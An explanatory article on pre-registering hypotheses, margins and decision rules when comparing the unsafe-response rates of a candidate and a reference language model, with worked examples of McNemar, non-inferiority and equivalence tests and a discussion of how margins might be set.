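# Pre-registering hypotheses and decision criteria when comparing the safety of language models

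## What is fixed in advance when two models are compared for safety

Pre-registration means writing down a study's hypotheses, methods and decision rules in a dated record that nobody can later alter, before anyone has seen the outcomes. Medical researchers adopted it first, followed by psychologists, and since about 2021 a few researchers have proposed it for work on language models. It can be used when a developer compares the safety of a model in service with that of a model ready to replace it. The developer wants to know whether the replacement produces harmful responses more often, and someone has to decide what result would stop the release.

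Suppose the developer sends the same 2,000 harmful requests to both models and collects one response to each. The model in service is the *reference model*, because it sets the standard, and its possible replacement is the *candidate model*. A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another language model, scores every response as safe or unsafe. The reference responds unsafely to 60 requests and the candidate to 70. Their *unsafe rates* are therefore 3.0% and 3.5%, and the difference (always candidate minus reference) is 0.5 percentage points (pp). Since both models received the same requests, the responses also form pairs:

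| | Candidate unsafe | Candidate safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference unsafe | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Reference safe | 50 | 1,890 | 1,940 |
| Total | 70 | 1,930 | 2,000 |

One reader could call the candidate slightly worse because it failed ten more times, an increase of a sixth. Another could run a standard significance test, find that chance alone would often produce a gap this size, and report "no significant difference". A product manager might call the candidate safe enough because the gap is well under one percentage point. All three have the arithmetic right but apply different rules, and the developer never set one. Since the results are already known, whoever writes the summary can pick the rule that gives the answer they want, perhaps without noticing.

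The failure counts also depend on how ambiguous responses are judged. Suppose the judge's instructions leave it unclear whether a response is unsafe when the model refuses but then supplies part of the information anyway. Models differ in how often they do this, so a ruling made after the fact can help one model more than the other. Reclassifying ten of the 4,000 responses as safe can change the result. If those ten are among the candidate's 50 solo failures, both models have a failure rate of 3.0%. If they are among the reference's 40, the split becomes 50 to 30 and the candidate is significantly worse on a standard test.

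### The statistical vocabulary

"No significant difference" refers to a *null hypothesis*, the claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. In the usual test, the null hypothesis is that the two models have the same unsafe rate. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the calculation's other assumptions were true. Here it is about 0.3, so two equally safe models would show a gap of ten or more, in either direction, in about three out of ten such runs.

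Researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is no larger than a cut-off called the significance level, usually 0.05 by convention. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the cut-off belongs to the design of a study and the p-value to its results, so nobody should change the cut-off after seeing the p-value. Two of the 25 common misreadings they list could do real damage in a safety decision. One is reading a p-value of 0.3 as a 30% chance that the models are equally safe. The other is treating that p-value as evidence that they are equally safe, when the same data would be unsurprising under many other hypotheses, including some in which the candidate is clearly worse.

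A *confidence interval* gives the range of those other hypotheses. The 95% interval for the difference contains every value that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. In the example, it runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 pp, so the candidate could be a little safer than the reference, or it could produce nearly 50% more unsafe responses. The "95%" means that, if the method's assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals it produces over many studies will contain the true difference.

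A *false positive* is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, such as finding a difference between two equally safe models. A *false negative* is a failure to reject a false null hypothesis, such as missing a real difference. The significance level limits how often false positives occur over many uses of a test. How often false negatives occur depends on *power*, the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false by a stated amount. The developer could have calculated beforehand that, if the models disagreed on 4.5% of requests, a test on 2,000 requests would have about an 18% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 pp. Even if the candidate really was worse by that amount, the study would have ended in "no significant difference" more than four times in five.

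In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found persistent misreadings of these statistics in every group. So a release committee that reads "no significant difference" will probably take it to mean "equally safe".

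### Why the order of events matters

A p-value depends on assumptions about the data and, as Greenland and colleagues note, on the assumption that nobody used the results to decide which analysis to present. If somebody did, the 5% limit on false positives no longer holds.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) use the term *p-hacking* for running many analyses on one data set and reporting only those that reach significance. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) reports the same researchers' simulation of 15,000 studies in which no true effect existed. An analyst free to choose between two outcome measures or their average found a significant result in 9.5% of studies instead of 5%. An analyst who could also add observations after a first look, drop one of three conditions and adjust for gender found one in 60.7%. Each of these freedoms has a counterpart in the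 developer's comparison, where someone may be able to choose between two judges, add requests, or drop a category of request as unfair.

Psychologists wanted small p-values because journals published them, but a company that wants to release a model is mostly tempted to seek a large one. Greenland and colleagues note that a p-value may be large because someone selected it for its size. The methods for getting a large p-value are more ordinary than classic p-hacking and probably easier to defend. Using fewer requests or a noisier judge is enough, because either lowers the power of the test.

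*Hypothesising after the results are known* means presenting an idea that came from the data as one that the data tested. If the candidate's failures cluster in requests about medicines, a report might claim that the team had suspected a medical weakness and confirmed it. But the responses that suggested the idea cannot also test it. People do this in good faith. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) points to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, and describes researchers who sincerely misremember what they set out to study. The paper also explains that counting the tests an analyst ran does not solve the problem. If different data would have led to a different test, the number of possible tests is unknown and the p-value has no clear meaning, even when the analyst ran only one test.

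A *confirmatory* analysis is one the researcher fixed before seeing the outcomes, while an *exploratory* analysis is one the researcher chose afterwards. Exploratory work is respectable and often produces interesting findings, but these are hypotheses to test later on new data.

The number of possible analyses grows very quickly in experiments on language models. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model family, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, and an author could have published any of them.

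Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that it is hard to see what pre-registration would add when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search through many variations without reporting the search. Vaccaro's argument seems stronger for safety comparisons, because cheap reruns only help people who can run the models, and before a release that often means the developer and a few invited testers.

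### Pre-registration and its neighbours

A researcher posts the plan to an independent registry, which dates and preserves it. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* also requires researchers to report every planned analysis, a step people tend to forget. Otherwise a developer could register five comparisons and publish only the most favorable one. Any difference between the registered plan and what the researchers did is a *deviation*. Nosek and colleagues accept deviations if the researchers report and explain them, because readers can then judge how much they matter.

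A registration date does not prove that a plan was written before the results were known. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) argues that pre-registration protects a study because the data do not yet exist, whereas anyone can run a released language model at any time. A developer could run the comparison privately, see the result and register the plan the next morning. The paper proposes running the registered analysis on the first suitable model released after registration. That remedy does not fit a question about two particular models, for which the nearest equivalent is probably a set of requests that neither model has yet received.

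A *registered report* is a stricter form of pre-registration in which a journal sends the plan to peer reviewers before the data exist. If they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. Reviewers can also catch design flaws while there is still time to fix them. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for using registered reports in natural language processing (NLP), and knew of no NLP journal that offered them.

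Machine learning researchers already have a safeguard called the *held-out test set*, a set of examples they keep apart while building a model and use once, at the end, to measure its performance. This guards against a model that fits its training examples but fails on new ones, but it doesn't stop researchers from choosing a convenient question. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how often users will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will reach ten shares can be close to 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts do. A model built on the same data to predict the number of shares explains about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the more flattering result without misusing the test set. Similarly, in the safety example, even if all 2,000 requests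 were new to both models, the developer could still choose the judge and the meaning of "safe enough" afterwards.

Publishing the code after a comparison lets other people run the same analysis and get the same numbers, which Vaccaro calls reproducibility. But the code doesn't show how many other prompts, settings and scoring rules the researchers tried before they settled on the published version.

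### A short history

Pre-registration began with drug trials. A 1997 US law required the National Institutes of Health to create a public register of certain trials for serious diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened on February 29, 2000, according to the register's timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*. Registration remained largely voluntary until the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) published *Clinical Trial Registration*. In it, eleven journals announced that they would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 only if its researchers had registered it, with its hypothesis and primary outcome, by the start of enrolment. The editors gave selective reporting as their reason and said they shared the blame, because they preferred positive trials and were least interested in inconclusive ones. Registrations rose in 2005, and *Update on the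 clinical trial landscape* puts the total at over 400,000 studies by May 2022.

Embarrassing results led psychologists to adopt pre-registration. In 2011, the field's most prestigious social psychology journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to show people responding to future events. *False-positive psychology* (2011) demonstrated how such evidence can arise. In it, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn p-hacked two real experiments until they had significant support for the claim that listening to a song changes a person's age. In a survey that Nelson and colleagues cite, about 65% of psychologists admitted leaving an outcome measure out of a report. The Open Science Framework, a website where researchers can register plans and share data, opened in 2012. AsPredicted, which reduces a plan to eight questions, followed in December 2015. Psychologists also asked for more detail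 than the trial registers did, especially a full analysis plan.

Researchers in language technology were slow to adopt pre-registration. Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of papers in their field and found four that mentioned it. They drew up lists of questions for researchers to answer before starting a study. Hofman and colleagues proposed a two-part form for predictive modelling, in which researchers complete the first part before training a model and the second before opening the test set. They tried it with six doctoral students. After a disappointing test result, three described next steps that involved going back to the test data, which the form is meant to prevent. Vaccaro's 2026 template covers experiments on the behaviour of AI agents. None of these proposals deals specifically with safety comparisons, though much of their content applies to them too.

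### The items of a complete plan

Most of the items below have a counterpart in Vaccaro's template. The margin and the decision rule matter more here because someone has to act on the result.

- Identify both models by exact version, together with any standing instructions and safety filters that surround them.
- State the hypothesis and the null hypothesis.
- List the test prompts, or the source and procedure that will supply them.
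- Set the number of prompts, the number of responses to each and the point at which data collection stops, and give the resulting power.
- Record the settings that control how the models generate text, and the rule for repeating a failed request.
- Define an unsafe response, and name the judge along with its version and instructions.
- Say how the analysis will treat blank, cut-off or unscorable responses.
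- Set the *margin*, the smallest difference in safety that would matter for the decision.
- Name the statistical test and its significance level.
- Write down the decision that follows from each possible result, including an *inconclusive* one, which shows the candidate to be neither acceptable nor unacceptable.
- If the comparison covers several safety properties, say which of them decide the outcome and how the analysis allows for testing more than one.
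- Disclose every pilot run and anything else that the team already knows about how the two models behave on these prompts.
- Mark each planned analysis as confirmatory or exploratory, and promise to report all the confirmatory ones and every deviation.
- Say where the dated record is, and when the plan, responses and code will become public.

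## Choosing the null hypothesis

The choice of null hypothesis determines who has the burden of proof. If the null is that the candidate model is as safe as the reference, anyone who suspects it is less safe has to supply the evidence, and the release goes ahead if that evidence is weak. If the null is that the candidate is unacceptably worse, the developer has to show otherwise before releasing it.

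### Four pairs of hypotheses

Let Δ be the true difference in unsafe rates (candidate minus reference) and m be the margin. A positive Δ means the candidate is less safe than the reference.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | What rejecting the null supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | Δ = 0 | Δ ≠ 0 | The unsafe rates differ |
| Superiority | Δ ≥ 0 | Δ < 0 | The candidate is safer |
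| Non-inferiority | Δ ≥ m | Δ < m | If the candidate is worse, it is worse by less than the margin |
| Equivalence | Δ ≤ −m or Δ ≥ m | −m < Δ < m | The rates differ by less than the margin in either direction |

The last three names come mostly from drug trials, and "non-inferiority" is misleading because a non-inferior candidate can be worse. In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of a drug that a trial shows to be both inferior and non-inferior, because its whole confidence interval lies on the worse side of zero but inside the margin.

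People accept a small loss because the new option usually has other advantages. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), which applies the non-inferiority test to prediction models, mentions lower cost, simpler implementation and easier interpretation.

### The standard error of a paired difference

All four tests depend on the *standard error*, which measures how much an observed difference typically differs from the true one by chance. Its derivation is short when both models answer the same prompts.

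Give each prompt a score D. It is +1 if only the candidate's response is unsafe, −1 if only the reference's is, and 0 if the judge scores both alike. The average of D over all n prompts is the observed difference in unsafe rates, d. Squaring turns every −1 into +1, so the average of D² is the share of *discordant pairs*, the prompts on which one model's response is unsafe and the other's safe. Call that share q. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which here is q − d². Averaging over n independent prompts divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

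SE = √[(q − d²) / n]

In the running example, d is 0.005 and the models disagree on 90 of 2,000 prompts, so q is 0.045. The standard error is √[(0.045 − 0.000025) / 2,000], or 0.47 pp. Treating the responses as two independent samples would give 0.56 pp.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the same variance for comparing the accuracy of a language model and an altered copy. Like their derivation, the formula assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from a larger population. If the prompts include twenty rewordings of one request, the formula gives too small a standard error, because the rewordings carry less information than twenty separate requests.

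### Running the tests

*McNemar's test*, which dates from 1947, is the usual any-difference test for paired data. If the models are equally safe, each discordant pair is as likely to count against one model as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The 1,910 prompts on which the models agree tell us nothing about which one is worse. The test statistic is the gap between the two kinds of discordant pair, divided by the square root of their total:

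z = (50 − 40) / √(50 + 40) = 1.05

This gives a two-sided p-value of 0.29. An exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of using the normal curve, gives about 0.34. The choice doesn't matter here, but it could if the p-value were near the significance threshold, so the plan should say which version will be used.

The superiority test checks for convincing evidence that the candidate's unsafe rate is lower. Because the observed rate is higher, the one-sided p-value is large (0.85).

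For non-inferiority, the observed difference has to lie convincingly below the margin:

z = (d − m) / SE

With a margin of 1 pp, z is (0.5 − 1.0) / 0.47 = −1.05 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.15, so the candidate fails. With a margin of 2 pp, z is −3.16 and the p-value is about 0.001, so the candidate passes.

A release note could therefore report "no significant difference in safety (p = 0.29)" and an internal memo could report "not shown to be acceptable at a margin of 1 pp (p = 0.15)", and both would accurately describe the same 4,000 responses. The memo's result wouldn't show that the candidate is unacceptable, because the data are also compatible with no difference.

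Changing the margin to 2 pp after the fact would remove the problem. But with a reference rate of 3%, that margin would allow the rate to rise to almost 5%, which is nearly two-thirds more unsafe responses.

### Why a null of "no difference" favours a weak test

Researchers have long misread "no significant difference" as evidence of no difference. Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors about this in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) reported the same mistake in psychology. The words "no effect" appeared in 108 articles from a single journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion rested on a non-significant result.

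In a release decision the mistake also creates a bad incentive. Suppose the developer had run the comparison with a tenth as many prompts, or ten times as many, and had seen the same unsafe rates and the same share of discordant pairs:

| Prompts | Any-difference test, p | Upper end of the 90% interval | Non-inferior at 1 pp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.74 | 2.97 pp | No |
| 2,000 | 0.29 | 1.28 pp | No |
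| 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.75 pp | Yes |

The normal approximation is rough at 200 prompts, but not enough to change the verdicts. Under the rule "release unless the candidate is significantly different", a developer who wants to release this model has an incentive to test it as little as possible. With 20,000 prompts, a difference of half a point would block the release. Under the non-inferiority rule, the model passes only in the largest test.

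If a candidate really is 2 pp worse and the models disagree on 4.5% of prompts, the any-difference test on 200 prompts would miss the difference about 75% of the time, which puts users at risk. A non-inferiority test with a 2 pp margin would wrongly pass that candidate about 5% of the time, whatever the number of prompts.

Testing a null of "no difference" can penalise precise studies, even when adequate power is required. Makers of generic drugs once used this approach to show that a copy reached the bloodstream in about the same amount as the original. They tested for a difference and, if they found none, checked that the test had an estimated 80% power to detect a difference large enough to matter. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) analyses this procedure. Suppose the largest acceptable difference is 20 units and a small study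 finds a difference of 10. The products count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the more precise study detects the harmless difference. The procedure also failed to limit false conclusions of equivalence to 5%, as many users believed it did. In the worst case, the rate was 6% for a study of about a dozen people and rose towards 20% as studies grew.

A non-inferiority test makes it harder to pass with a small sample, but it does not protect against a measure that misses unsafe responses. Suppose the judge overlooks half of the unsafe responses from each model. True rates of 3% and 5% are then measured as 1.5% and 2.5%, so the difference shrinks from 2 pp to 1 pp, and a candidate that is truly 2 pp worse may well pass a test with a 2 pp margin. The FDA warns that sloppiness, which tends to make a superiority trial fail, can produce a false success in a non-inferiority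 trial. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) makes the same point in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

The prompts can also be at fault. If they rely on tricks so old that both models refuse every one, the difference is zero and the interval is very narrow, but nobody has learned anything about safety. Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial finds two drugs to be alike, because both may have worked or neither may have. The EMA regards a third group of patients on a placebo as the ideal check, where ethics allow it. A comparison of language models could instead include a third model that the developer already knows to be less safe. If the test can't distinguish that model from the reference, its result for the candidate is very weak evidence.

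### Two one-sided tests and the 90% interval

The null hypothesis for equivalence is that the candidate is either worse or better by at least m. Schuirmann's *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST) tests these two possibilities separately. The first test is the non-inferiority test, which tests whether the difference is convincingly below +m. The second tests whether it is convincingly above −m. The researcher concludes that the models are equivalent only if both tests are significant, so the larger of the two p-values must be below the significance threshold.

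With a margin of 1 pp, the running example gives p-values of about 0.15 against +1 pp and 0.001 against −1 pp. The larger p-value is 0.15, so the developer can't claim equivalence. With a margin of 2 pp, both p-values are about 0.001 or smaller, so the developer can claim equivalence.

Although there are two tests, each at the 5% level, the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%. The true difference can't be both above +m and below −m, so at most one part of the null hypothesis can be true, and the test of that part wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time.

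The same reasoning explains why researchers read equivalence from a 90% interval. A one-sided test at 5% rejects every value more than 1.645 standard errors above the observed difference, and a second test rejects those more than 1.645 standard errors below it. The values that neither test rejects run from 0.5 − 0.78 to 0.5 + 0.78, or −0.28 to 1.28 pp. This range is the ordinary 90% confidence interval because it leaves out 5% at each end. If it lies entirely between −m and +m, both tests succeed. For non-inferiority, only the upper end matters. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the interval and the pair of p-values as one decision expressed in two ways.

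A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, used McNemar's test and found that four models' accuracy differed significantly between the languages, by at most 4.8 pp. It also ran TOST on twelve models, and the differences for all twelve were within a margin of 10 pp. That margin may be sensible for puzzles, but it would be absurdly wide for an unsafe rate of 3%.

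### The 5% and 2.5% conventions

Drug regulators are often stricter than this. The FDA typically judges non-inferiority from a 95% interval, which amounts to a one-sided test at 2.5%. The EMA's draft applies that level to superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence. In the running example, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1.43 pp, so the verdicts for margins of 1 pp and 2 pp stay the same. With a margin of 1.4 pp, the p-value would be about 0.03, so the candidate would pass at 5% but fail at 2.5%.

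Margins and confidence levels vary even within medicine. When the FDA assessed reteplase, a drug for heart attacks, the data had to rule out a 1.05 pp rise in the death rate compared with an older drug, using a one-sided 95% interval, which is a 5% test. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an AI evaluation that borrows the method, cites the CAP-IT trial of amoxicillin in children with pneumonia, which used a 90% interval and a margin of 8 pp.

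The drug regulators' reasons also apply only partly to language models. The FDA's guidance is about whether drugs work, and it expressly excludes using these designs to evaluate safety. One reason the FDA is cautious is that, if the margin is too wide, a new drug compared only with an old one could pass the test without having any effect. The EMA's draft is closer to the language model case because it includes "non-inferior safety", meaning that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

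Computing research has no settled convention either. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the 95% interval for equivalence and non-inferiority, whereas *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 90% bounds. As an additional check, the second paper tested whether compressed code-writing models were non-inferior to fuller versions, with a margin of 3 points. After adjustment for multiple tests, the p-values for two of the model sizes were 0.051. When results are this close to the threshold, readers need to know that the threshold was set beforehand. The plan should therefore specify the significance level and whether it is one-sided, because "5%" alone could mean either convention.

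### What each kind of error costs

*False reassurance* means approving a candidate that is unacceptably worse, and a *false alarm* means holding back an acceptable one. In an any-difference test, the significance level limits how often false alarms occur when the two models are equally safe, while the rate of false reassurance depends on the sample size. A non-inferiority test reverses this, so the significance level limits the rate of false reassurance.

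Researchers usually choose a 5% significance level and 80% power without much thought. In an any-difference test, this means a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a difference of the size the test was designed to detect. That balance makes sense for a scientist who wants to avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but it is hard to justify when the aim is to protect users.

For a given number of prompts, lowering one risk raises the other. With 2,000 prompts, a 1 pp margin and disagreement on 4.5% of prompts, the non-inferiority test offers these trades:

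| Chance of approving a candidate that is 1 pp worse | Chance of failing a candidate that is exactly as safe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 59% |
| 2.5% | 44% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 20% |

To choose a rule, the developer has to compare the loss from false reassurance with the loss from a false alarm. Suppose, for simplicity, that one candidate in ten is 1 pp worse than its reference and the other nine are exactly as safe. The average loss under a rule is then 0.1 × (risk of false reassurance) × (loss from false reassurance) + 0.9 × (risk of a false alarm) × (loss from a false alarm). If false reassurance is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the significance level that minimizes the average loss is about 13%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the best level is about 1.4%. The conventional 5% is best when the ratio is about 30.

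The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody knows exactly how much harm each error would do. But a false alarm about a model that sometimes gives rude answers mostly means a delay for the developer, while false reassurance about one that helps people make weapons could do far more harm, so it makes little sense to test both at the same level out of habit. The developer bears most of the consequences of a false alarm, while users and strangers bear much of the harm from false reassurance, which is a good reason for someone other than the product team to set the level. When every available trade-off between the two errors looks bad, it is usually better to use more prompts, since a larger sample reduces both risks.

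### Matching the null to the claim

A release check calls for a non-inferiority test. The developer wants to replace a model that people already use, and should have to show that the replacement is not unacceptably worse. The test is one-sided because a lower unsafe rate is no reason to stop a release.

A claim that the candidate is safer calls for a superiority test. With enough prompts, though, a developer could establish an improvement as small as 0.1 pp. To claim a worthwhile improvement, the developer should replace the null Δ ≥ 0 with Δ ≥ −m, so that rejecting it shows a gain larger than the margin m. If a superiority test fails, developers may be tempted to claim instead that the new model is "at least no worse". The EMA's draft rarely allows drug companies to make that switch once a trial has started, partly because a margin chosen late can be fitted to the data. It accepts testing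 for both superiority and non-inferiority if the company registers both aims beforehand and accounts for multiple testing.

A null hypothesis of "no difference" is suitable when someone claims that a change has had an effect. For example, a researcher who says that further training damaged a model's safeguards should have to prove it. This null is also suitable for routine monitoring, where a significant result means that an engineer should look for a bug.

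Kübler and colleagues at Amazon built an exact, one-sided McNemar test for this kind of detection, with equal accuracy as the null and lower accuracy as the alternative. They applied it to several versions of Meta's Llama and Mistral's Small models, using up to 25,282 benchmark questions. Many of the versions used *quantization*, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Rerunning an unchanged model altered the scores on 1.3% of the questions, and the test correctly did not flag this as a loss of accuracy. It flagged a version of the smaller Llama that had lost 0.79 pp of accuracy (p = 0.00002) and a version of the larger one that had lost 0.29 pp (p = 0.025).

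However, a test that detects no degradation does not show that the copy is as good as the original. Kübler and colleagues warn that a model that barely passes may still be slightly worse, and Singh (2026) writes in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that "detection is not certification". A developer who says that a compressed copy is unchanged is claiming equivalence, and should declare a margin and run TOST. Singh examined 16 such claims in research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

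The two approaches can seem to disagree about the same model. The version that lost 0.79 pp had a standard error of 0.19 pp, so the upper end of the 90% interval for its loss is about 1.1 pp. This version is worse according to a detection test, but it would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2 pp margin. Both papers measured accuracy, so their error rates are weak evidence about safety, but the same logic applies to unsafe responses.

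For a compressed copy, equivalence is usually a better choice than non-inferiority, because a large fall in the unsafe rate would also be a change. It might mean that the copy now refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. However, equivalence in the overall rate does not show that the two models behave the same on each prompt. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. In the running example, the unsafe counts differ by only ten, but the candidate fails on 50 prompts that the reference handled safely. A test on the overall rate will not show whether one of those 50 failures matters far more than the rest.

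## How large a difference in safety matters

A difference can be statistically significant without being *practically significant*, meaning large enough to change what someone should do. In a big enough test, almost any real difference becomes statistically significant, however small. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, notes that with its more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant.

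The margin depends on what unsafe responses do to people, so researchers can't derive it from statistics. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, asks researchers to justify the margin on practical, clinical or economic grounds before they see the data. For a release, this means deciding how much less safe the candidate model could be before the developer ought to keep the reference model.

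### Differences, ratios and odds

A margin needs a scale. The *risk difference* is the difference in unsafe rates used so far, and the *risk ratio* is the candidate's rate divided by the reference's. The *odds* of an unsafe response are the unsafe share divided by the safe share, and the *odds ratio* divides the candidate's odds by the reference's. Here is the same 2 pp rise on all three scales:

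| Reference rate | Candidate rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 pp | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| 3% | 5% | 2 pp | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| 10% | 12% | 2 pp | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 30% | 32% | 2 pp | 1.07 | 1.10 |

A rise of 2 percentage points is minor for a model that already responds unsafely to 30% of prompts, but it triples a rate of 1%. Ratios can also mislead, because going from 0.01% to 0.02% doubles the rate but adds only one unsafe response in every 10,000.

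The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when failures are rare but can differ widely from it when they are common (a rise from 30% to 60% doubles the risk but gives an odds ratio of 3.5). Its advantage is that counting safe responses instead of unsafe ones inverts it. This isn't true of the risk ratio, which in the table's first row is 3 for unsafe responses and 0.98 for safe ones. But few people can picture odds, so the odds ratio is a poor scale for a margin that a release committee has to agree on.

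Choosing an absolute margin also requires a forecast of the reference model's failure rate. The FDA had a similar problem with drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. As general care improved, fewer patients died even without the drugs, so the same proportional benefit saved fewer lives per hundred patients, and a margin in percentage points became too generous. For later drugs, the agency switched to ratios. The tenecteplase trial had to rule out a death rate 1.14 times that of an older drug, and the upper confidence limit on the ratio was 1.104. A developer who expects a reference rate of 3% and sets a margin of 1 percentage point allows the rate to rise by a third. If the reference model then fails on only 0.5% of the new prompts, the same margin allows the rate to triple.

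A ratio margin is hard to test when the reference model rarely fails. The permitted increase shrinks with that model's failure rate, so the test needs far more prompts, and if the model never fails, the ratio is undefined.

In the running example the observed ratio is 70/60, or 1.17. Its confidence interval is easiest to calculate on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error for paired data is approximately

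√[discordant pairs / (candidate failures × reference failures)] = √[90 / (70 × 60)] = 0.146

The upper end of the 90% interval is 1.17 × e^(1.645 × 0.146), or about 1.48. The candidate therefore fails at a ratio margin of 1.33 and passes at 1.67. These margins correspond to differences of 1 and 2 percentage points when the reference rate is 3%. A cautious plan would set both a ratio margin and a percentage-point margin and require the candidate to pass both, so that an unexpected reference rate can't make the rule lax.

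### Extra incidents at the planned volume of use

The most concrete way to justify a margin is to count the additional unsafe responses it would permit. Suppose the candidate will handle 10 million conversations a month, and one in 2,000 contains a harmful request of the kind tested. That makes 60,000 such requests a year, so each percentage point on the unsafe rate adds 600 unsafe responses. If the developer decides that 600 more a year is the most it could accept, then

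m = tolerated extra incidents / expected harmful requests = 600 / 60,000 = 1 pp

The weak step is assuming that the unsafe rate on test prompts will hold in use, because test prompts are not a sample of real requests. Suppose half the test prompts concern medicines and half concern fraud, while only a tenth of real harmful requests concern medicines. A candidate that is 2 pp worse on medicines and no worse on fraud would be 1 pp worse in the test but only 0.2 pp worse in use. The test can just as easily understate the difference. People who want harmful answers rephrase their requests until something works and then share what worked, so a few weak spots can account for a large share of real incidents. The calculation therefore gives only an order of magnitude, and the plan should include the source of the traffic figures.

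A fixed tolerance of 600 extra incidents also gives unsuitable margins when traffic is very low or very high. For a specialist tool that receives 1,000 harmful requests a year, it would justify an absurdly large margin of 60 pp. For an assistant with a hundred times the example's traffic, it gives a margin of 0.01 pp, far below what a test on a few thousand prompts can resolve. A ratio margin solves the problem for the small tool, but the popular assistant needs either a much larger test or some other kind of evidence.

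### Severity, and harms for which any increase is disputed

Six hundred workable plans for defrauding pensioners are worse than six hundred rude replies. The FDA expects a stricter margin when treatment failure has an irreversible outcome, such as death. A developer can likewise set a margin for each type of harm in inverse proportion to its seriousness. If helping with fraud is ten times as bad as an insult, a margin of 1 pp for insults implies 0.1 pp for fraud.

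Developers may want to argue that a more helpful candidate deserves a wider safety margin. Drug regulators differ somewhat on this. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. Under the EMA's draft, a company may not widen the margin at the planning stage because of advantages it merely assumes, and should demonstrate them separately. The EMA's position seems better for language models, since nearly every developer believes its new model is more helpful.

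Scaling by severity stops working for catastrophic harms, such as when prompts ask for help in making a biological weapon. Some people would say that no increase is tolerable when a single response could contribute to thousands of deaths. Others would answer that keeping the old model also carries some risk, and that refusing to name a tolerated increase only hides the number. Tolerating no increase means setting the margin to zero, which turns the non-inferiority test into a superiority test, so the developer would have to prove an improvement with every release. A candidate exactly as safe as the reference would pass only 5% of the time.

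That may be a reasonable demand for such a harm. But the developer should not pick 0.5 pp just because the budget allows it. The EMA's draft calls it bad practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a difference that matters. It says the company should acknowledge that it can't show what it hoped to show. For catastrophic harms, a plan can state in advance that comparing rates won't settle the question, and require other evidence, such as expert review of every unsafe response and tests of whether the model has enough knowledge to be of real help.

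### A fraction of what existing safeguards achieve

Drug regulators often derive a margin from the benefit of the older drug. In the *fixed-margin method*, researchers pool earlier trials that compared the older drug with a placebo. They take the lower end of the confidence interval as the benefit they can rely on, then decide how much of that benefit would be acceptable to lose. The FDA set its 1.05 pp margin for reteplase this way. The older drug had lowered the death rate by an estimated 2.6 pp, the lower end of the interval was 2.1 pp, and the agency required a new drug to keep at least half of that 2.1 pp.

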